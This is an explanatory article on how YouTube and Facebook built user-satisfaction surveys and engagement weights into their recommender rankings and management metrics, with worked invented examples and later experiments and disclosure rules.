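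A satisfaction survey could not easily have been used to evaluate each of the 150 changes, because YouTube would have needed hundreds of thousands of answers per group each time to detect a similarly small effect on satisfaction. In *You know what's cool?*, Goodrow (2017) wrote that the billion-hour milestone represented people's "enjoyment" of the videos, but the number of hours watched could not establish that.

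YouTube made some decisions that it expected to reduce watch time. In 2015 it noticed sensational, tabloid-style videos on people's homepages and stopped recommending them. One, called "World's Worst Parents", had a thumbnail of a baby in a pot on a stove. After three weeks watch time was down by half a percent, but within three months it had recovered and risen further. In 2021 Goodrow put the gain at 0.5% over two and a half months, compared with continuing to recommend the videos.

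Both accounts come from the same executive, and neither includes a margin of error or describes the experiment. If the accounts are right, a team that judged the change by watch time after three weeks would have reversed it. YouTube's managers kept the change because they thought it was better for viewers, although they had no evidence yet that it would also increase viewing.

### Asking viewers whether they were satisfied

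Accounts disagree about when YouTube's recommender began using satisfaction. Doerr's book gives 2015. *YouTube Now Tracks 'Quality Watch Time'* (Bergen and Shaw, 2019) reports that a YouTube spokeswoman gave 2016. *YouTube sharpens how it recommends videos despite fears of isolating users* (Reuters, 2017) describes a feature that arrived in January 2017. The dates may refer to different steps, such as the first surveys and the first ranking model to use them widely.

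Jim McFadden, who had built the "watch next" system, told Reuters that the idea came from watching particularly good videos, including a speech by the writer David Foster Wallace. YouTube had almost no data on how much McFadden had liked them. He also worried that many people felt they were wasting hours each night on sports highlights, comedy clips and makeup tutorials.

YouTube was by then surveying nearly 10% of its users. In one version of the survey, people rated a video from the past week on a five-step scale from "one of the worst" to "one of the best", with "great" second highest. The ranker used the answers to predict which videos people would rate highly, and gave less weight to thumbs up and thumbs down, which people use for different reasons.

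This question addresses McFadden's first concern better than the second. Someone could call each of twenty comedy clips "great" and still regret the evening. The survey also didn't measure accuracy. Goodrow admitted to Reuters that some people would say they were satisfied with a video claiming that the moon landing was a hoax, and the system would then recommend it more widely. Reuters added that YouTube's main goal was still to maximise viewing time.

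### The ranker of 2019

YouTube published the next stage in a technical paper. Zhao, Hong and colleagues (2019), in *Recommending What Video to Watch Next*, describe a model that scores a few hundred candidates to follow the video a user is watching. It predicts two kinds of behaviour:

- **Engagement objectives** include clicks and time spent watching.
- **Satisfaction objectives** include likes, dismissals and the ratings people give to recommendations.

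"Satisfaction" is a generous label for the second group, because it includes predictions of whether people will press "like". That is engagement by the usual definition, and it is one of the actions that Reuters said YouTube had come to trust less. Only some of the predictions in the group concern people's answers to YouTube's questions.

The ranker combines its predictions by what the paper calls "weighted multiplication", with weights that engineers set by hand to do well on both engagement and satisfaction. The paper gives neither the weights nor the exact formula. One natural form raises each prediction to a power, so that a low value for any of them pulls down the whole score:

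Score = (predicted minutes)ᵃ × (predicted chance of a high rating)ᵇ

In the invented video service, the bicycle lesson has 4 predicted minutes and an 85% chance of a "satisfied" answer, while the celebrity quarrels have 11 minutes and a 60% chance. Treating a "satisfied" answer as a high rating gives these scores:

| Weight on minutes (*a*) | Weight on rating (*b*) | Bicycle lesson | Celebrity quarrels |
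|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.40 | 6.60 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.89 | 3.96 |
| 1 | 3 | 2.46 | 2.38 |

The lesson ranks first only if the rating has about three times the weight of the minutes. A company could therefore truthfully say it ranks by both satisfaction and engagement while still producing almost the same feed as before. Without knowing the weights, outsiders can't tell how much the surveys changed what people saw on YouTube.

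The paper does report live tests of the model's design. Predicting many behaviours with one network can make some predictions worse, so the engineers divided part of the network into "experts" and let each prediction use a different mixture of them. Compared with a smaller conventional network, the version with eight experts raised time spent on recommended videos by 0.45% and survey ratings by 3.07%. A conventional network of the same size raised them by 0.1% and 1.89%. Much of the gain in ratings therefore came from using a larger model. Better predictions improved both outcomes, so the tests don't show how YouTube would choose if it had to give up one for the other.

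### "Quality watch time" and "valued watchtime"

YouTube was also changing its metrics at the management level. In April 2019, Bergen and Shaw reported, citing people familiar with the plans, that the company had introduced two new metrics in the previous two years. One counted all the time people spent on YouTube, including reading and writing comments. The other, "quality watch time", was supposed to identify videos that did more than keep people on their phones.

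YouTube had not yet decided how to calculate the second metric, but the same people said that both metrics were already influencing search results, advertising and payments to creators. YouTube declined to comment on the metrics. Its stated aim by then also included "responsibility", which viewers' answers may not reflect. Becca Lewis, a Stanford researcher, pointed to Red Ice TV, a channel that critics accused of promoting white supremacy. Its five latest videos had more than 30 times as many likes as dislikes, because their viewers mostly agreed with them.

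In September 2021 Goodrow described a more precise metric, "valued watchtime". YouTube asks viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and counts the time they spent on it only if they give it four or five. Since most people never answer, a model predicts their ratings, and engineers check its accuracy against answers withheld from its training. Christakopoulou and colleagues (2020), at Google, reported a response rate of roughly 2% for such surveys in their systems.

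This metric still favours long videos. If ratings don't depend on how long people watch, the expected valued watchtime is the predicted minutes multiplied by the chance of a high rating. The first row of the table above shows this calculation, with the quarrels scoring nearly twice as high as the lesson. A two-minute answer can never contribute more than two minutes, even if it delights the viewer.

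Goodrow also wrote that people might report being very satisfied with videos claiming that the Earth is flat, but that YouTube did not want to recommend them. YouTube therefore handled accuracy separately from its satisfaction metric. It had human evaluators judge whether videos were misleading or harmful, trained classifiers on their judgements and demoted what it called "borderline" content. After the demotions began in 2019, American viewers spent 70% less time on borderline videos recommended from channels they didn't subscribe to.

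### From a hand-tuned formula to a learned one

YouTube has since replaced the formula with a small neural network, with about 10,000 parameters, that learns how to combine the predictions (Wu, Chang and colleagues, 2024, *Learned Ranking Function*). YouTube introduced it on the watch page, then on the homepage and in Shorts. The network's main reward is "user satisfaction on watches", added up over the current video and the user's later activity, with later rewards counting for less.

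The model assumes that a user looks down the list and, at each video, either clicks, moves on to the next or leaves the page. To maximise total satisfaction under this assumption, the ranker should sort videos by:

Chance of a click / (chance of a click + chance of leaving) × lift

Lift is the future satisfaction expected if the user clicks on the video, minus the amount expected if the user leaves without clicking. Suppose video A has a 10% chance of a click, a 10% chance of making the user leave and a lift of 6, so its score is 3.0. Video B has a 5% chance of a click, a 1% chance of making the user leave and a lift of 4. It scores 3.3 and ranks first, because a user who doesn't click on B will almost always go on to see A.

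The subtraction matters because someone who leaves the page may find something better through search or on the homepage. When engineers set the value of leaving to zero, satisfaction from recommendations on the watch page rose by 0.2%, but satisfaction across YouTube fell by 0.46%.

The first version of the new ranker raised YouTube's main satisfaction metric by 0.21% over the hand-designed formula, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04% to 0.38%. Adding the chance that a user leaves raised the metric by another 0.66%. The engineers also added automatic constraints to keep secondary objectives steadier. A change to the model's design had moved one of these objectives by 13.15% before the constraints, and the same change moved it by 1.46% afterwards. Wu and colleagues don't name the secondary objectives or say how much of the main metric YouTube will give up for them.

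The paper's title refers to "long-term user satisfaction", but the model learns from the past few days of activity and the tests lasted about a week, so a video that proves useful a month later would get little credit for it. The paper relies on an earlier one for the definition of its satisfaction metric.

Company statements have become less specific about the goal as the ranker has become more complicated. PPC Land's *Subscribers skip 90% of uploads in their feed, YouTube director says* reports that YouTube's Beaupré named "long-term user value" as the objective, judged by whether people return and feel that YouTube delivered. Beaupré said that no metric was a good indicator of value by itself, citing a viewer who keeps watching for a payoff that never comes. This claim is more cautious than "by definition", but it is also much harder for an outsider to check.

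### Facebook's new goal

Facebook began with a broader aim than YouTube's. In December 2017 two of its researchers, Ginsberg and Burke, wrote that passively scrolling through posts might make people feel worse, while interacting with people they cared about could be good for them. The next month its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that he was changing the product teams' goal from helping people find relevant content to helping them have more "meaningful social interactions".

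Facebook also had a commercial reason for the new metric. Metz, of CNN Business, found in internal documents that people were commenting, liking and resharing less in late 2017, and that Facebook quickly planned the metric in response. This motive is compatible with believing that conversation is good for users. But while Facebook could count comments to check whether it had reversed the decline in activity, it would need a measure of well-being to tell whether people were better off.

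Zuckerberg told investors that Facebook had for years asked a panel of thousands of people about the most meaningful content they had seen, on Facebook or elsewhere. He said the company would count the interactions that people reported as meaningful and design its systems to match the panel's answers. As he described it, the metric counted interactions, although the panel was asked about content. Facebook didn't publish the full questionnaire, the response rate or the results.

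In 2020, Stray reconstructed the system from these statements. In that reconstruction, a model learned from existing data to predict which posts would lead to a meaningful interaction, and Facebook added the prediction to its ranking objective. The documents disclosed the following year showed a cruder formula, in which Facebook assigned points to likes, comments and other actions, including replies to event invitations, and considered the relationship between the people involved. *Embedding Societal Values into Social Media Algorithms* (Bernstein, Christin and colleagues, 2023) describes the formula as a weighted combination of likes, reactions, reshares and comments.

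These points lost most of the meaning in the panel's answers. A person on the panel could say that a quarrel with a stranger had not been meaningful, but the formula still gave points for every comment in it. The relationship term could reduce the points for strangers, but it couldn't distinguish a kind reply from a cruel one between cousins. The public accounts also don't explain how Facebook turned the panel's answers into points for each action.

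### The 5% fall in time spent

Facebook told investors that changes to video had reduced time spent on the service by about 5%, or 50 million hours a day, in the last quarter of 2017. These figures imply that people had been spending about a billion hours a day on Facebook, as much as YouTube had aimed for. Facebook described video as a passive experience and said it was now favouring videos that encouraged interaction.

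Stray takes the fall as a sign that the new objective had enough weight to change what people saw. This is uncertain because the fall came in the quarter before Zuckerberg announced the new goal for the News Feed, and Facebook attributed it to updated video recommendations and "other quality changes". The fall shows that the company was willing to lose some viewing, but not how strongly the points later affected the feed.

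Facebook also didn't publish an evaluation of the change to its feed. In Partnership on AI's account, Stray calls this the biggest weakness of the effort, because Facebook had inferred the link between meaningful interactions and well-being from earlier research. Facebook's 2018 survey of 100,000 people gives that inference little support, since it found no difference in well-being between people with and without the new ranking.

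### Five likes for an angry face

In 2016 Facebook gave users five emoji as alternatives to the like: "love", "haha", "wow", "sad" and "angry". *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), a Washington Post article based on the internal documents, reports that Facebook's ranking counted each of these reactions as five likes from 2017. Facebook took a reaction as a sign that a post had made a greater emotional impression, because choosing an emoji takes more effort than pressing "like" (Nieman Lab, 2021).

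Effort is reasonable evidence that someone cares about a post, but it doesn't show whether they are glad to have seen it. These invented predictions for one user show what the weight could do:

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of an emoji reaction | Score if an emoji counts as 1 like | Score if an emoji counts as 5 likes | Score if "angry" counts as 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's baby | 20% | 4% ("love") | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
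| A political insult | 4% | 12% ("angry") | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.04 |

The weight Facebook chose for emoji reactions puts the insult ahead of the baby, whereas equal weights would reverse the order. Facebook set that weight before it publicly announced meaningful social interactions as its new goal, so the goal can't be the original reason for the weight.

Facebook staff saw the risk early. The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight* quotes an employee who warned of a "higher ratio of controversial than agreeable content" and of opportunities for spam, abuse and clickbait. Nieman Lab reports that Zuckerberg also acknowledged that people could use reactions to show dislike.

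Facebook gave the same extra weight to all five emoji reactions, so it did not single out anger for promotion. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* called headlines about the documents misleading for this reason, since they mostly focused on the angry emoji. But the equal weighting was also the formula's flaw, because a violent image that drew many angry faces could get the same boost as good news that drew as many hearts.

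Facebook later reduced the weights on emoji reactions, and in September 2020 it cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero. This can reverse the order of two posts, as the last column of the table shows. The change doesn't affect angry comments, which earn points regardless of what they say.

### What followed for news and misinformation

Publishers could see which stories now spread most widely. Nieman Lab summarises a 2019 report that found articles on divisive topics such as abortion, religion and guns were more prominent after the change. Angry reactions dominated many publishers' pages, and Fox News drew nearly twice as many of these reactions as any other publisher. This fits the staff's warnings, but American politics was also changing in those years, and a comparison over time can't separate the effects of politics from those of Facebook's change.

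Bernstein and colleagues conclude that Facebook's attempt to promote conversation between friends increased the spread of misinformation. In a later experiment, Facebook's use of "worth your time" surveys reduced views of misinformation, which suggests that the company could have reduced this side effect by relying more on users' survey answers and less on their behavior.

Facebook also surveyed users, asking which posts were "bad for the world", and tested a ranking that demoted such posts. Bernstein and colleagues recount that the company cancelled those efforts because people used Facebook less. The survey did inform the ranking formula, but managers then judged the result by how much people used the service. YouTube had faced a similar choice over tabloid videos and accepted the early fall in use.

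Facebook's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, defended the ranking when the documents appeared. He said that Facebook had tested several versions before launch and done significant research, and that the goal was to improve people's experience, according to an article reproduced by Canal Meio. His reply does not include the test results. If those results include the panel's ratings of the posts each version promoted, publishing them would show how closely the points matched what people had called meaningful.

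### Back to relevance

By 2026 Facebook's parent company, Meta, was surveying Reels viewers on how well a video matched their interests. This was close to relevance, which Zuckerberg had told teams to move away from in 2018, and a viewer could give the highest rating without having any contact with another person. Meta's short-video ranker also predicted how long people would watch, although Facebook had described video to investors as passive.

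## Coarse metric or built-in objective

YouTube and Facebook each turned a goal for the whole service into scores for single videos or posts. But a rating of one video doesn't capture regret over a whole evening of watching, and Facebook's points didn't distinguish a kind comment from a cruel one. A company can avoid these problems by measuring satisfaction only for the platform as a whole, but then satisfaction doesn't affect the ranking. This happened in the invented video service, where the celebrity quarrels stayed ranked above the bicycle lesson.

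The two levels differ in five main ways:

| | Platform-level metric | Ranking objective |
|---|---|---|
| Fit to the individual | One decision for everyone | A separate order for each user |
| Data needed | Answers from a random sample of users | A prediction for every user and candidate item |
| Delay | Can wait weeks or months for an outcome | Needs a number within a fraction of a second |
| Strength of optimisation | Usually a choice between two versions | A choice among hundreds of items at every request |
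| Possible changes | Anything the team controls | The order of the candidates |

A flawed survey question does more damage as a ranker's objective than as a metric for launch decisions, because picking the best of 1,000 scores favours large errors much more than picking the better of two does. A company that makes 150 launches a year based on the same question will also drift towards what the question gets wrong, but more slowly, and people review each launch.

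The two levels also respond differently when circumstances change, because a monthly survey collects new answers while a ranker relies on a model of earlier ones. Stray notes that many machine-learning models stopped working at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. After such a change, predicted satisfaction could stay high while actual satisfaction fell, so a company that builds satisfaction into its ranker still has to survey users regularly.

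### What an average hides

Suppose the video service tests a change that makes 90% of users better off by 1 point on a 100-point satisfaction scale and the other 10% worse off by 5 points. The mean rises by 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4 points, so the service ships the change. Managers would disagree about whether to accept that exchange, but they can't discuss it unless they know about the loss.

The main obstacle is knowing which users to look at, not a lack of data. The average for the 10% is about 3.2 times less precise than the overall one because it rests on a tenth of the survey answers. But their loss is 12.5 times as large as the overall gain, so it is about four times as easy to detect if the team knows who they are. The service may record who is new or has a slow connection, but it probably doesn't record who is trying to watch less. Checking many groups also produces false alarms. If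 a change does nothing, a team that checks 40 groups at the usual 5% threshold will find about two "significant" effects.

An A/B test can't count the users a change makes worse off, because each user sees only one version. Suppose 70% of users are satisfied with the old product and 71% with the new one. The test results would be the same whether 1% of users became satisfied and nobody else changed their mind, or 30% became satisfied and 29% became dissatisfied.

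Comparisons over time can also mislead. Stray mentions Simpson's paradox, in which the direction of an effect depends on how finely an analyst divides the population. Suppose half of a service's users live in a country where 80% are satisfied and half in a country where 60% are, so overall satisfaction is 70%. A year later, satisfaction has risen to 81% in the first country and 62% in the second, but four-fifths of users now live in the second. Overall satisfaction has therefore fallen to 65.8%.

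If the video service could apply its change only to the 90% who benefit, the mean would rise by 0.9 points instead of 0.4, and nobody would lose. This is the main attraction of an objective for each individual, but it requires the service to know who would benefit.

### How personal a personal score is

Survey answers reveal much less about one person than about a crowd. Suppose that users who watch, like and skip the same videos still differ in how satisfied they are with celebrity quarrels, and that these differences have a variance of 0.1. Each answer also contains noise with a variance of 1, because people have moods, some quarrels are better than others, and thumbs slip. The reliability of a user's average answer is the share of its variance that comes from real differences between people. After *n* answers, it is:

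Reliability = 0.1/(0.1 + 1/*n*)

| Answers from one user | Reliability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.50 |
| 40 | 0.80 |
| 90 | 0.90 |

The best estimate of the user's satisfaction is then a mixture:

Estimate = reliability × user's own average + (1 − reliability) × average of similar users

If similar users average 3.5 out of 5 and this user's only answer is a 2, the estimate for this user falls only to 3.36, because it is mostly the group's average. Even after ten answers, the group's average makes up half of the estimate.

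Few users give ten survey answers. At Kuaishou's rate of fewer than one answer per 10,000 views, someone who watched 200 videos a day would need at least 500 days to give ten, and their tastes might change in that time. A ranker can still personalise its predictions from its abundant data on users' behaviour. But if two people behave alike and only one of them regrets it, the model will give them nearly the same score, even though such differences are a large part of the reason for running a survey.

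The same answers are very informative at the platform level. One answer from each of 10,000 such users is enough to estimate their average satisfaction to within about 0.02 points.

Participants in the 2020 workshop that Partnership on AI describes suggested paying a panel of users to answer more often, perhaps daily. Ninety answers in three months would bring reliability to 0.9 for panel members. For everyone else, the ranker would still have to infer satisfaction from the behaviour of similar users.

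### Scoring a feed one item at a time

Even perfect predictions for each item can produce a poor feed, because the value of an item depends on what else the user sees. Partnership on AI gives the example of a simple news ranker that fills all ten top places with articles about Donald Trump because each gets high engagement. A reader might find any one of them worthwhile and still want to know what else happened. Rankers often include rules against repetition. X, for example, lowers the score of a second post by the same author. A fixed rule doesn't measure how much variety a particular user wants.

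Samsun Knight, who teaches marketing at the University of Toronto, modelled a slower form of the problem in the *Journal of Cultural Economics* in 2026. *Why Spotify Might Work Better If It Were Worse at Its Job* is Knight's summary of the model. In the model, people need to hear an unfamiliar style several times before they appreciate it, and they tire of it if they hear it too often. Knight imagines an algorithm in 1978 that recommends early hip-hop to listeners used to disco and funk. Few respond, so the algorithm drops it before anyone has had time to like it.

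A platform can make this mistake in two ways. It may understand how tastes develop but judge results over too short a period. Or it may treat engagement as a measure of fixed quality, even though its own recommendations have shaped what people are used to. In the second case, its predictions can become extremely accurate as long as it keeps recommending the same things, a situation economists call a self-confirming equilibrium.

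A much simpler model than Knight's, with invented numbers, shows how accuracy can go with a bad result. A listener hears only disco and hip-hop. If *k* of the last 20 songs were in a given style, the listener's enjoyment of the next song in that style is:

Enjoyment = quality + 0.02 × *k* × (20 − *k*)

The familiarity bonus is 0 for a style the listener never hears or hears exclusively, and 2 for one that makes up half of what they hear. Disco has a quality of 4.0 and hip-hop 3.8.

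| Share of hip-hop | Enjoyment of a disco song | Enjoyment of a hip-hop song | Average enjoyment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.0 | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| 10% | 4.7 | 4.5 | 4.7 |
| 50% | 6.0 | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| 100% | 4.0 | 3.8 | 3.8 |

Disco scores 0.2 higher than hip-hop in every row. A ranker that predicts enjoyment perfectly and always picks the higher-scoring song will therefore play only disco, and the listener will get 4.0 per song instead of 5.9. A less accurate ranker that mistakenly picked hip-hop one time in ten would provide about 4.7. Knight also finds in the full model that some prediction error improves listeners' welfare, but too much reduces it.

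A platform-level metric has an advantage here, because an A/B test compares whole feeds. A test of an all-disco feed against a half-disco one would favour the mixed feed if it ran long enough for tastes to adjust. This condition is hard to meet, since Knight notes that tests typically run for weeks or months while tastes in music develop over years or decades.

Salvador (2026) points out in *Highly accurate streaming recommendations can still leave users bored* that the model contains no data on how real subscribers behave. A service could add variety on purpose instead of relying on errors, and Spotify has tried something close to this. Salvador reports that in tests on millions of users, a new podcast recommender helped people find up to 14.3% more new shows and increased listening outside their usual habits by up to 5.4%.

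*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* reports an experiment on 8.5 million Netflix users in which better recommendations moved plays from a few hugely popular titles to a larger number of moderately popular ones, and engagement rose. This does not contradict Knight's model, because the result concerns variety across the whole catalogue rather than in what each member watches. If one member watches only Korean thrillers and another only baking contests, Netflix's total viewing is more varied than if both watch the same hit, but each member may still eventually get bored. Testing Knight's model would require following individuals for long enough to see whether they tire of what they get.

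### Serving each person and serving a community

Suppose a town has two news apps, and each gives every reader five good local stories a day. One shows everyone the same five, while the other chooses from hundreds for each reader, so neighbours rarely read the same story. Readers might be equally satisfied with both, or even prefer the second. But only the first makes it likely that people at a council meeting have read the same report on the budget.

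*Commonality in Recommender Systems* (2023) makes this kind of objection to the usual metrics for cultural content. They measure how well a system works for individual users, or how much exposure individual providers get, but not how billions of recommendations together shape what a population watches, likes and knows.

Average satisfaction has the same limitation, because it adds up individual answers. Moving a goal to the platform level therefore doesn't by itself make it a community goal. Stray argues that community well-being is more than the sum of individual satisfaction, and that what suits each person can harm others. An online shop could satisfy every customer while selling goods with high carbon emissions, which also harm people who have never used the shop. To account for this harm, its managers would have to track emissions, and few shops know the carbon footprint of everything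 they sell.

A metric for a community can also mislead. Stray warns that measured polarisation might fall because minority voices had gone quiet. A team would need to know who had stopped posting before treating the fall as an improvement.

### Changes that a ranker cannot make

In Stray's example, a team responsible for its users' well-being replaces personalised ranking with chronological order, a change that no term in a ranking formula could make. A management metric can also justify changing the rules on who may contact whom.

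A team can make little use of this freedom if the company judges its staff by something other than the coarse metric. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre, observes that employees' performance measures and incentives are often closely tied to engagement. It also observes that chronological feeds can worsen users' experience, so although the coarse metric can give a team a reason to try one, the team still has to find out whether it helps.

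Removing shared posts from Facebook feeds also goes beyond adjusting scores. *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, describes an experiment that tested this around the 2020 American election. Participants saw 30.6% less content from untrustworthy sources, and political news fell by more than half. They also knew less about the news afterwards, and their polarisation did not change significantly. A team responsible for reducing exposure to untrustworthy sources would have launched the change, even though a team responsible for a better informed public would have rejected it.

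A management metric also needs to be narrow enough for a team to improve. Cunningham and colleagues report that platforms were able to reduce teenagers' unwanted contact from strangers but found it quite difficult to improve their general well-being. To reduce unwanted contact, a team could restrict who can message teenagers, and it would learn from the survey fairly soon whether that had worked.

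### Learning from rewards that arrive late

Several methods try to combine the platform level's slow, broad outcomes with the ranker's speed. Salvador mentions one called "Impatient Bandits". Spotify researchers have tested this approach, which uses early signals to estimate whether a listener will stay with a new podcast for two months. A bandit algorithm tries several options and gradually shifts towards those that work best. An ordinary bandit would have to wait two months to learn whether each recommendation had worked.

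An impatient one makes forecasts in the meantime. Suppose podcasts differ in how many days their new listeners tune in over two months, and that the true averages have a variance of 9. An individual listener's total varies around the podcast's average with a variance of 100. A forecast based on the listener's first week is right on average but noisier, with a variance of 400. With 100 listeners, the same reliability formula gives:

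| Information | Noise in the podcast's average | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts after one week | 400/100 = 4 | 9/(9 + 4) = 0.69 |
| Actual totals after two months | 100/100 = 1 | 9/(9 + 1) = 0.90 |

Most of the useful information is available after a week. The service can begin to promote or drop the podcast then, and replace the forecasts with actual figures as they come in.

The method depends on how well past podcasts predict new ones. If listeners warm slowly to a demanding history series, forecasts based on comedy shows will be too low, and more listeners won't correct them. The service could then drop the series before its two-month results arrive, much as Knight's algorithm drops hip-hop. Two months of listening is also still only behaviour. It is better evidence of value than one click, but people keep up habits they don't much value.

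### Letting users write instructions

A user who is tired of celebrity quarrels could say so, and the service would not have to infer it from ten noisy survey answers. *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes controls, introduced on 13 October 2026, that accept requests in ordinary language for both the main feed and Reels. Users can also correct the system's inferences about their interests by adding or removing topics. After they mark a post "interested" or "not interested", Facebook may ask what they liked or disliked about it.

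Threads, another Meta service, lets users ask to see more or less of something by writing a public post that begins "Dear Algo". According to Meta (2026), the request changes the user's feed for three days, and others can apply it to their own feeds by reposting it.

These instructions supplement the ranking objective. Trattner (2026) notes in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* that Facebook combines them with its existing signals, and asks what happens when a user's later behaviour conflicts with an instruction. In the invented service, under its first set of weights, the quarrels scored 12.3 and the bicycle lesson 6.2. If "fewer celebrity quarrels" reduced the quarrels' score by 30%, to 8.6, they would still come first. The instruction would have to cut the score by about half before this user noticed any difference. If the user then watched one more quarrel, the predictions might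 rise again.

Trattner, who studies news recommenders, proposes keeping an explicit pause in force for its stated period unless the user deliberately ends it. Reading one article about a disaster shouldn't cancel a request for a month without disaster videos. A vaguer request to "show less" could remain one signal among many, as long as the platform makes that clear.

Users may also need help describing what they want. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) tested two ways of writing instructions for a feed. When an interview helped people specify their preferences, the resulting feed had about a quarter less content they disliked than their original feed, and over 10% more content they approved of. When people filled in a structured specification by hand, their ratings did not change significantly. Each method was tested on different participants and compared with their original feeds, so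 the study gives better evidence that the interview helped than that it worked better than the manual method.

Few people use the ranking controls they already have, so most may never write an instruction, although conversation is easier than a settings menu. Stray adds that everyone can get exactly the feed they ask for without the result being good for their community. Written instructions make the feed better suited to the people who use them, but the company still has to choose a default objective.

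### Ranking items and surveying people

Another approach is to rank items by whatever can be scored quickly, and judge the ranking by asking people about their lives and attitudes months later. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge, which found no change in well-being, did this with five rankings. Researchers chose three of them through a competition and added two of their own. Polarisation in the table means hostility between supporters of opposing parties, and the figures are in standard deviations:

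| Ranking | What it did | Effect on polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moved down insults and moral outrage | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives took unexpected positions | Not significant |
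| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value | Not significant |
| Add News | Added relevant stories from 95 credible news sources | −0.044 |

Together, the five rankings reduced polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other party narrowed by about 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 100, as people became warmer towards the other party and cooler towards their own. Stray and colleagues compare this with an average increase of 0.6 points a year in the United States over recent decades, so the change equals about two and a half years of that increase. People's general trust in others rose by 1.7 points out of 100.

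Three of the experiment's ten main outcomes changed significantly. If none of the rankings had any effect and the outcomes were independent, there would still be a 40% chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level. The polarisation result barely reaches that level, so on its own it would be weak evidence. An earlier ten-day experiment on X, reported in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), supports it. According to Stray and colleagues, moving hostile posts down narrowed the same gap by 2.1 points. About three-quarters of the participants reported no effect on their experience of X, so they were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

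The other two outcomes in the Challenge show why a company would want several metrics at the management level. Users' reported experiences on the platforms worsened by 0.038 standard deviations. The largest declines came from Add News (−0.068) and Challenging Stereotypes (−0.064), while the ranking that promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones did no significant harm. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 minutes on X.

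Add News had the largest estimated effect on polarisation and the worst on users' experience. A ranker can't determine whether that trade-off is worthwhile. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* suggests that news about the other side may be unpleasant to read even when it reduces hostility, and notes that the researchers had little chance to test the rankings on users beforehand. The paper's title fits the result on X better than those on Facebook and Reddit, although the losses in engagement were small.

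The researchers could change only what people saw on desktop computers, but most social media use is on phones. They expect the effects would be larger if a platform adopted such a ranking for everyone, because friends would share posts that were less hostile and creators would adapt. That is plausible, but creators could also learn to imitate whatever the classifiers label as compassion. Several members of the team are now building open-source recommenders for Bluesky and related apps, where such rankings could run in normal use.

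In the Challenge, the surveys judged the rankings but didn't shape them. Another group of academics planned to close that gap with Meta. WIRED's *A Unique Experiment That Could Make Social Media Better*, an essay by members of the group, explains the design:

1. For three months, the researchers repeatedly ask paid volunteers about their experiences on Facebook, such as spending time with friends or getting good advice.
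2. They model how the answers change with the sources and topics in each person's feed.
3. They repeat the experiment, this time choosing content that the model predicts will lead to better answers over time.

This design addresses two of the weaknesses described above by asking about the feed over a period instead of single posts, and by asking each person many times. With the variances in the earlier example, 13 weekly answers would give a reliability of 0.57. The third step is essential because the pattern found in the second step may not be causal. Someone going through a lonely month might see fewer posts from friends and also give gloomier answers. If people feel better when the ranker deliberately shows them more posts from friends, the posts probably helped.

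The study would still train and evaluate its ranking with the same survey, so a quirk in the questions could affect both. The researchers present their questions as an example and say any survey measure could take their place. They negotiated a contractual right to publish and, if the project stopped, to explain why. They had not yet run the experiment when they wrote the essay and do not appear to have published results since.

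### Who picks the metric, and what outsiders can check

Companies usually choose these metrics by themselves. Stray found no public record that Facebook or YouTube had consulted the people their new metrics were supposed to benefit. Stray argues that a company should say which community a metric is meant to benefit before choosing it, because that determines whose interests are considered. "All users" is also a choice, and it makes it easy to overlook the residents of one city or people who don't use the service.

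European law gives outsiders more information about the ranking objective than about the management metric. Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to disclose a recommender's main parameters and, as Trattner explains, to describe the ways users can influence them. Article 38 requires very large platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling. A company can comply with both articles without revealing how it decides which changes to launch. X's published weights also don't reveal which metrics led its managers to choose them.

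*Better Feeds*, a 2025 report from the Knight-Georgetown Institute, recommends disclosures that would fill this gap. According to the institute's summary (Knight-Georgetown Institute, 2025), platforms should publish the input data and weights in their recommenders, the metrics they use to measure long-term value to users, and the metrics they use to evaluate product teams.

The last of these may be the safest to publish. Creators who learn that a copied link counts for 40 times as much as a like know what to ask their followers for, but they can do little with the knowledge that a product team must raise satisfaction over twelve months. Publishing it would also let outsiders compare a company's stated purpose with what it rewards, so a platform that promises time well spent but pays its teams for minutes watched would have to explain the difference.

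Knowing the metric is not enough to know the result, but outsiders can check some results themselves. They can ask a platform to pause a topic, then count how often it comes back, or use a browser extension to test a different ranking. IEEE 7010, a standard that catalogues well-being indicators, suggests comparing users with non-users before and after a change. If life satisfaction rose from 7.0 to 7.1 among users and from 7.2 to 7.4 among non-users, the estimated effect would be −0.1. This assumes the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, which is doubtful when they differ in age or health. In 2020, Stray knew of no published example of such a comparison.

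Only the company can run a long randomised experiment across its whole service. Moehring and colleagues therefore propose that platforms keep some users out of design changes for at least 12 months, publish aggregated results and submit to independent audits. The auditors would need results for separate groups of users as well as overall. Otherwise, a change that lowered the outcome score by 5 points for one user in ten and raised it by 1 point for the rest would appear in the published results only as an average gain of 0.4.
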